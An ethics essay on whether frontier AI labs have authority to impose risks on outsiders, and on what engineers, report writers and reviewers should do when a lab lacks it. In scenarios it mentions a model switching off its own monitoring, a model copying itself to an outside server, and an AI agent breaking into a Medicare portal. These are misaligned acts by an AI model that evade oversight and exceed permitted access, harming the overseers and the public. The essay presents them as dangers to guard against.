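Traffic is a risk that public authorities have considered and allowed, although they may have allowed too much of it. Legislatures that pedestrians help elect set speed limits, require licenses and insurance, and make manufacturers meet safety standards, so car companies don't decide by themselves how much danger pedestrians should live with. This answers an objection the defender might raise, that nobody thinks car companies need authority over pedestrians even though pedestrians can't refuse traffic.

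Cars came before most of these rules, and the first people who built them probably weren't all acting wrongly. When a risk is small, a company can reasonably start selling a product and let the law catch up, but this becomes harder to defend as the possible harm grows. Suppose the engineer's model raises the yearly chance that criminals shut down a hospital from 1 percent to 3 percent. Across 1,000 hospitals, the expected number of shutdowns rises from 10 to 30 a year. A truck company that expected its new model to close 20 extra hospitals a year couldn't justify selling it by saying that trucks are legal. Lawmakers also might not get a chance to learn from an AI catastrophe, as they can from the first car accidents.

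Lawful conduct is also weaker evidence that a lab has the authority to decide for others when the industry is new. A legislature that has studied a risk and chosen to permit it has decided on its citizens' behalf, but in a new industry it may not have noticed the risk yet. HeadTopics reports that the agent got into the Medicare portal without breaking any current law, and Albanese said the law had to catch up in some cases.

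### Different labs and different decisions

A lab can have enough authority to make one decision but not another. Christiano suggested judging states' legitimacy domain by domain, and this approach suits companies even better, since nobody expects them to have general authority. A lab may decide which programming language its staff use, since this mostly affects people who agreed to work there. It may also release a model that drafts emails slightly better than the last one, as long as it follows the law and the added danger to outsiders is small.

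A lab has a weaker claim to release a model that could help criminals attack hospitals unless a public authority representing the people in danger has examined the evidence and permitted the release. In Europe, the Commission could now do this. Elsewhere, patients may have to rely on the lab's own judgment.

A lab's claim to authority to decide for others is often weakest when it keeps the model to itself. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, so they can't object to how the lab uses it. The Medicare agent was internal, and Australians learned about it months after it had broken into their government's website. An engineer who trains such agents can't promise outsiders a chance to object before anything happens.

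No lab has shown that it has the authority to decide for everyone whether to build systems that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states. A lab doesn't make rules for states, but if its projects could kill people in all of them, it seems reasonable to require at least the same consent. Amodei's call for governments and companies to slow down together suggests that he doesn't want labs to decide alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. Even if he is right, the lack of such an agreement wouldn't give Anthropic the authority to decide.

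Labs also differ in how accountable they are to outsiders. OpenAI's treatment of Australia falls between prompt disclosure and Google's silence until a reporter asked. These differences matter even though none of the labs has authority over the patients, because a lab can meet Buchanan and Keohane's criteria to a greater or lesser degree.

Integrity is harder to compare, because a lab can keep its promises more easily by promising less. Anthropic openly replaced its old pledge to pause before having to break it, so it didn't violate its own procedures. But Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals it uses to justify its existence. A company that says it exists to make AI safer fails that test if it predictably makes the AI race more dangerous. Whether Anthropic does so depends on how much it speeds up its rivals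 and how much it restrains them, and estimates of both are uncertain.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution can be legitimate without meeting all their criteria, if there is no acceptable alternative and it has the resources and the will to correct its defects. A lab that believes careless rivals would take its place could claim this exception, but it would then have to work on its defects. Supporting mandatory reporting and letting in outside evaluators are good signs, but refusing to give anyone outside the company the power to stop a dangerous project would be a bad one.

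Even if a lab qualified for the exception, its claim to keep operating would be stronger than its claim to make every decision for outsiders. The engineer's committee could ask a public authority to examine the test results before the committee releases her model. If it has time to ask and chooses not to, it can't say that an emergency forced it to decide for the patients.

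## What staff may do if the condition fails

Suppose the committee never asks a public authority about the model, and the engineer concludes that her lab has no right to decide how much danger hospital patients should face. She can then no longer justify what she does by citing her role, and has to take the patients into account herself.

A staff member may still do whatever a private person could rightly do. If training the model is wrong, ignorance or pressure can reduce her blame. She may be under pressure, for example, because her right to live in the country depends on keeping this job.

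How much she loses in practice depends on what the lab wants her to do. Imagine that managers give four employees these instructions:

- A technician is to replace failing disks in the data center.
- The engineer is to start training a stronger model, although the monitoring system that the lab promised to install first is six weeks late.
- A report writer is to leave a known failure out of a report to an outside evaluator. In one test, the model switched off its own monitoring.
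- A release reviewer, whose written job is to judge safety, is to weigh the revenue from an early launch as well.

The lab might be legitimate, it might do enough good to be justified without being legitimate, or it might be neither.

### Routine work

If the lab is legitimate, the technician may replace the disks. She may almost always do so in the other two cases too, because replacing a disk doesn't wrong anybody and requires no special permission.

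Someone might object that the disks store the training run. Kutz, whose view Pauer-Studer sets out, holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong done by others are accountable for it, even if their part makes no difference. When one friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, each can say "we had a picnic." If the lab wrongs the patients, a technician who shares its aims can also say "we did it," though the training would have gone ahead without her.

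This seems right about people who knowingly work toward the wrong, but it doesn't show that she should let the disks fail. The same machines may run the software that detects intruders. If the lab is neither justified nor legitimate, she has good reason to find out what her data center is for, and perhaps to look for other work, but she should probably keep replacing disks until she leaves.

### Training before the safeguards are ready

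If the lab is legitimate, the engineer can let her managers decide whether the schedule is wise. But they promised to have the monitoring system running first, so the new instruction conflicts with the lab's own rule. Someone with the authority to change the rule may have looked at the risk and changed it, in which case she can normally go along. Or her manager may just be trying to meet a deadline. She should find out which, and by Renzo's standard she should check more carefully the worse a mistake would be.

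If the lab is justified but not legitimate, she has to weigh the risk herself. She is choosing between training the model now and training it in six weeks, so waiting would forgo only six weeks of the model's benefits. Suppose the model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year. A six-week wait would then lead to about 115 deaths that the model could have prevented (1,000 × 6/52). If training without monitoring adds a 1 percent chance of an incident that would kill 20,000 people, the expected loss is 200 lives, so she should wait. If the added chance is only half a percent, the expected loss is 100 lives, and training now is slightly better. Even then, the people in danger may not be the ones the model would save, and they could object that they weren't consulted.

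If the lab is neither justified nor legitimate, its success gives a staff member almost no reason to hurry. The lives the model would save still count, because they would count for anyone. But she would need evidence that this lab would use the model to save them, and a lab that generally does more harm than good is unlikely to do so.

### Leaving out the failed test

The report writer should refuse in all three cases. A lab can justifiably withhold some things from an evaluator, such as working instructions for an attack, as long as it tells the evaluator that something is missing. But the writer's manager wants the evaluator to believe that nothing is missing. A prosecutor expects a defense lawyer to keep her client's secrets, but the evaluator has no reason to expect this omission.

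The manager can't appeal to the lab's legitimacy, because a lab can't claim to have considered a danger carefully while it hides evidence of it from the people it asked to check. Collins adds in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that the pursuit of profit is legitimate only within a wider system that forbids lying, forgery and theft. She concludes that these prohibitions become part of an employee's role, so if she is right, the report writer is doing his job when he refuses.

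The good a lab does also does little to justify hiding a failure. If an honest report would delay a valuable model, the lab can disclose the failure and argue that it isn't serious enough to justify a delay.

The report writer may have an excuse, however, if, for example, his manager tells him that someone set the test up incorrectly and he reasonably believes it. If he suspects a pretext, he should ask to see the logs before he deletes anything.

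### Whether the reviewer may ignore the safety rules

The release reviewer in a legitimate lab is in much the same position as Keen, the nuclear regulator, and the reviewer's mandate excludes revenue. Managers can overrule her openly, as Parliament overruled Keen, or change her mandate. But they shouldn't get her to quietly factor revenue into her safety verdict, because readers will think the verdict is only about safety.

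If the lab isn't legitimate, then on Russell's account its roles can't exclude any reasons. The engineer must consider the patients, but the reviewer must also consider the revenue. Awkwardly, this seems to mean that a lab could free its staff from its own safety rules by losing its legitimacy.

A natural reply is that ordinary duties to outsiders support those rules whether or not the lab is legitimate. A burglar who starts a fire by knocking over a lamp has no authority in the house, but he still has to put the fire out. Likewise, the reviewer has to consider whether a release would endanger patients.

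This reply covers most of what the rule protects. No private person may trade strangers' safety for an employer's profit. A justified lab's revenue matters because of the good it would fund, such as safety research. If the lab isn't justified either, its revenue matters very little, and the reviewer has the least reason to weigh it.

But ordinary duties don't always require what the rule requires. Suppose the rule requires two teams to test every model before release. The first team found nothing wrong, the second is a week behind, and the model would help rescuers find people buried by an earthquake today. In a legitimate lab, the reviewer would have to refuse approval and send the case to someone who can make exceptions. If the rule didn't bind her, she might reasonably conclude that she should approve the model herself. Safety rules can also hurt people, as Keen's did when patients went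 without scans, so outsiders may not want the stricter choice.

Other ordinary considerations also favor following the rule. If the lab has told hospitals that its reviewers judge only safety, some hospitals may have relied on this and skipped their own checks, so she would mislead them by quietly counting revenue. She also has reason to distrust her own judgment, since her salary depends on sales and her managers will press her hardest when a delay is expensive. She should therefore usually follow the rule, and if she thinks an exception is right, she should say so openly rather than simply call the model safe. Still, unlike Keen, who could stop thinking about isotopes once she knew her mandate, the reviewer has to keep asking whether the rule is doing more harm than good.

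### Changing the job from inside

Collins thinks people often have an obligation, as part of their role, to change what the role demands of them. Her example is a financial advisor who can pass her probation only by steering customers into risky investments. Collins calls this an imposed demand, because other people place it on the advisor. But the bank also has a fundamental purpose, which it couldn't lose without becoming a different organization. If that purpose is to provide satisfactory financial services, the advisor's fundamental obligation is to give sound advice. She should therefore use her position to challenge the sales targets. She might begin by raising them with colleagues or superiors, and in an extreme case might go public.

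On this view, if the lab's purpose includes developing AI safely, the release reviewer's job requires her to resist the instruction about revenue, so her job doesn't conflict with her conscience.

Her manager could reply that the lab's real purpose is to make money. Collins accepts that an organization's purpose can be highly contestable, and she doesn't think executives settle the matter by declaring one. She also argues that even a company that seeks only profit must respect moral limits, because it is capable of attending to them. A company that publishes a statement on human rights only to improve its image still shows that it understands what human rights are. Frontier labs publish a good deal about their values, so they could hardly deny having this capacity.

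That argument seems sound, but it makes the lab's purpose much less important, because the reviewer's obligation now comes from moral limits that apply to everybody. Collins would still call it a role obligation, since the role helps determine what she has to do. Anyone who cares about the patients has a reason to want the instruction withdrawn, but the reviewer's role lets her read the test results, speak at the meeting and refuse to sign. On this view, her duty to press for reform rests on the patients' claims and doesn't depend on the lab's legitimacy.

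Collins accepts that some organizations, perhaps including some criminal ones, may be unable to respond to moral reasons at all, and she doubts that their members have any reason to perform their roles. Most labs aren't like that. But if the reviewer has objected to five launches and her managers have ignored her every time, she has little reason to expect a sixth memo to work.

She can also refuse a particular task and carry on with the rest of her job. Some developers have resisted less openly, by deliberately writing poor code when their employers asked them to build unethical products, according to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025). This is usually a bad idea at a frontier lab. Colleagues may unknowingly build on the faulty code, and a hidden flaw in a powerful model could hurt the people the developer meant to protect. Nobody has to answer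 an objection they don't know about, whereas an open refusal at least makes the manager explain the instruction or find someone else to carry it out.

### Acting together

A lab can easily reassign the work of one employee who refuses, but it can't do that with half its engineers. Suppose each of 100 engineers would refuse to train the new model without monitoring if at least 40 others did the same. If each expects to be alone, nobody refuses. If 60 of them sign a letter saying they would refuse on those terms, all 100 learn that at least 40 others are willing to join them.

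Staff at rival labs used this reasoning during the dispute over military AI in early 2026. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds signed "We Will Not Be Divided." They urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. It is unclear whether the letter affected the deal OpenAI then signed.

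*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, addressed the US government instead. Its signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Because companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, the signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and the number had passed 1,200 when Nolan (2026) published *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

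Many of the signers run the companies in question. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and senior figures from Google DeepMind and Meta. They didn't all want the same thing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

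They could sign the same statement because it asked for so little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that it called for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. He considers this good drafting. It also made the statement easy for employers to accept. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement.

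The statement does address the weakness in the labs' authority. The signers asked a government to work with other countries on decisions that the labs now make alone. If this succeeded, someone with a better claim to represent the patients might decide how fast to proceed.

But signing the statement doesn't make it permissible to carry on as before. The engineer could sign and would still have to decide whether to start training the model. Chief executives and chief scientists can do much more than sign. They could immediately start designing the mechanisms. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on the statement that he would like labs to do this voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

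### Telling outsiders

If the report writer refuses to leave out the failed test, his manager may give the report to someone else. The writer will have taken no part in the deception, but the evaluator still won't know that the model switched off its monitoring. Unless someone inside the lab is willing to correct the report, the writer can prevent the deception only by telling the evaluator himself.

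He has a strong case for doing so because the failure is serious, he has seen the evidence, and the evaluator can act on it. He should normally go to someone senior first, unless he has reason to think they would destroy the logs. He should also reveal no more than he has to. For example, he should give the evaluator the test result, but he should not give a newspaper instructions for switching off the monitoring.

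An employee asked to hide evidence from an evaluator has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. If van der Vossen is right that obligations to an institution don't extend to doing injustice, the agreement can still bind him to keep quiet about salaries and source code, but not to help deceive the evaluator. This holds even if the lab is legitimate. Estlund expects people to comply once a responsible process has considered their protest, but hiding evidence from the evaluator corrupts that process.

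The engineer has a weaker case for going to a regulator about the late monitoring system. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the lab should wait six weeks, and she may not know what other precautions it has taken. Her case would be stronger if the lab were telling the public that the system was already running, because she would then have a plain fact to report, and outsiders couldn't protect themselves without it.

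### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Joe Carlsmith joined the company and wrote an essay about doing so. He also helped write Claude's constitution, which concedes that a wiser civilization would be more cautious, so a person can evidently work for a lab without thinking that society has handled AI well. But someone who also believes that the lab lacks the authority to impose its risks can't justify joining by pointing to the role it offers, so he has to justify what he will do there.

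Resignation ends a person's part in the work. On Kutz's view this matters even if the lab replaces her within a week, because she is no longer one of the people who can say "we did it." Resigning may not help the patients, though. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may be less likely to object to the next instruction. She can reduce this risk by explaining publicly why she left, as far as she can without revealing anything dangerous. She should also give enough notice for someone else to take over any work that protects outsiders.

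The technician may be right to stay even in a bad lab if she maintains the software that detects intruders. Staying is harder to justify for the engineer if she works on making a dangerous model more capable and nobody listens to her. She may believe that she can do more good from inside, which is sometimes true, but a good salary also gives her a reason to believe it. She could test the belief by deciding in advance what would change her mind. For example, she might tell a friend that she will leave if the monitoring system still isn't running by March.

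### Whether this asks too much of junior staff

A 24-year-old in her first job may not know enough to judge a frontier model, and her manager can end her career at the lab with one bad review. It seems unfair to make her responsible for decisions the chief executive ought to get right.

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, examine how developers think about their responsibility. They argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI but unjustifiably marginalized as moral agents. They drew on existing studies (12, according to Devdiscourse) in which researchers had asked developers about their moral agency, and conducted no new interviews.

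Griffin and her colleagues compare the developers' answers with three conditions for moral agency that they take from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Developers must see themselves as more than their roles, have a community that will question their choices, and work somewhere that lets them act on their judgment. The researchers conclude that developers consider themselves responsible for more than their role. However, some had never seriously considered how their code might affect society, and others had stopped raising concerns because they expected managers to ignore them. Many wanted to discuss ethical questions but had few colleagues they trusted.

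The AI engineers in Widder and Nafus's *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023) had a narrower sense of responsibility and often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to address. Both findings can be true, because people can feel responsible in general and still think a particular question is someone else's to address.

All of this evidence is self-reported, so it is a weaker guide to what developers would do if a manager told them to leave out a test result. Developers at frontier labs may also differ from developers elsewhere.

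Devdiscourse summarizes four excuses that Griffin and her colleagues discuss. Developers say they didn't intend the misuse, that they couldn't have predicted it, that their employer made them do the work, or that the harm was inevitable. The replies, in the same order, are that someone who foresees misuse should design against it, that people who select and refine the data are well placed to anticipate it, that developers often have more discretion than they admit, and that they should still try to reduce an inevitable harm.

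These replies work better against senior staff than against beginners. A lead engineer who chooses the training data can hardly claim not to know what is in it, but a new employee who fixes one bug at a time may know very little about how the model will behave and may have little or no discretion. Ignorance and compulsion can therefore be genuine excuses, and they are strongest for the people with the least power. They don't make the act right, but the managers who withheld the information or made the threat deserve more of the blame.

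What a junior employee ought to do also depends on what she would risk and what the action would achieve. She risks little by asking whether the committee has seen a test result. She may risk a good deal by refusing to deceive an evaluator, but we expect people in any job to refuse. It would be much harder to justify demanding that she resign without savings, or go to a regulator on a suspicion alone. Collins warns that people who do the right thing alone often attract resentment and discipline, which makes them less able to change the organization. A junior employee can therefore reasonably look for allies before she makes a stand.

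She also needs other people to check her thinking. In an interview for Raith's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin says that a developer who specializes in fairness soon discovers half a dozen definitions of it that can't all be satisfied, and that learning to handle them takes a community that cares about getting it right. The same is true of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train. A lab that gives junior staff nobody to consult can't fairly blame them when some of them decide wrongly.

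### Whether a lab could still function

A lab with 3,000 employees couldn't train anything if they all reargued the case for AI before every task. Collins explains why large organizations depend on people who mostly do as they are told. Once an organization has more than about 150 members, they can't all know one another, and the division of labor keeps them from knowing what everyone else is doing. An employee who overrides her instructions may upset a plan she knows nothing about. Collins therefore thinks there is a strong moral presumption in favor of obedience, and that overriding it would often be hubristic.

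The presumption depends on staff having good reason to believe that the organization generally behaves decently. A public inquiry in Australia found in 2018 that the country's largest banks had forged customers' signatures and charged fees to people who had died. A clerk who knew nothing about this could reasonably trust her bank. Once she found out, she could no longer assume that the fees she processed were legitimate, but she didn't have to question unrelated practices, such as how the bank ordered stationery.

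Similarly, an employee who decides that her lab lacks legitimacy doesn't have to reconsider every instruction. Most instructions, like the technician's, involve nothing that would be wrong to do without a role. She needs to rethink only those that could seriously harm outsiders, and few employees receive such instructions every day.

Staff should sometimes act without deliberating. Suppose a model starts copying itself to an outside server, and the lab's procedure requires the on-call security engineer to cut the connection. She should do it immediately, even if she thinks the lab has no right to train such models, because the model could escape if she takes a few minutes to reflect. Her reason to follow the procedure is the danger to other people, and that reason would be just as strong if the lab had no legitimacy.

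Some work would still slow down. If the engineer won't train the model until she knows who has examined the danger to hospitals, the lab may miss its launch date. But the lab can answer her question, and if a public authority has examined her test results and allowed the release, she has much less to reconsider.
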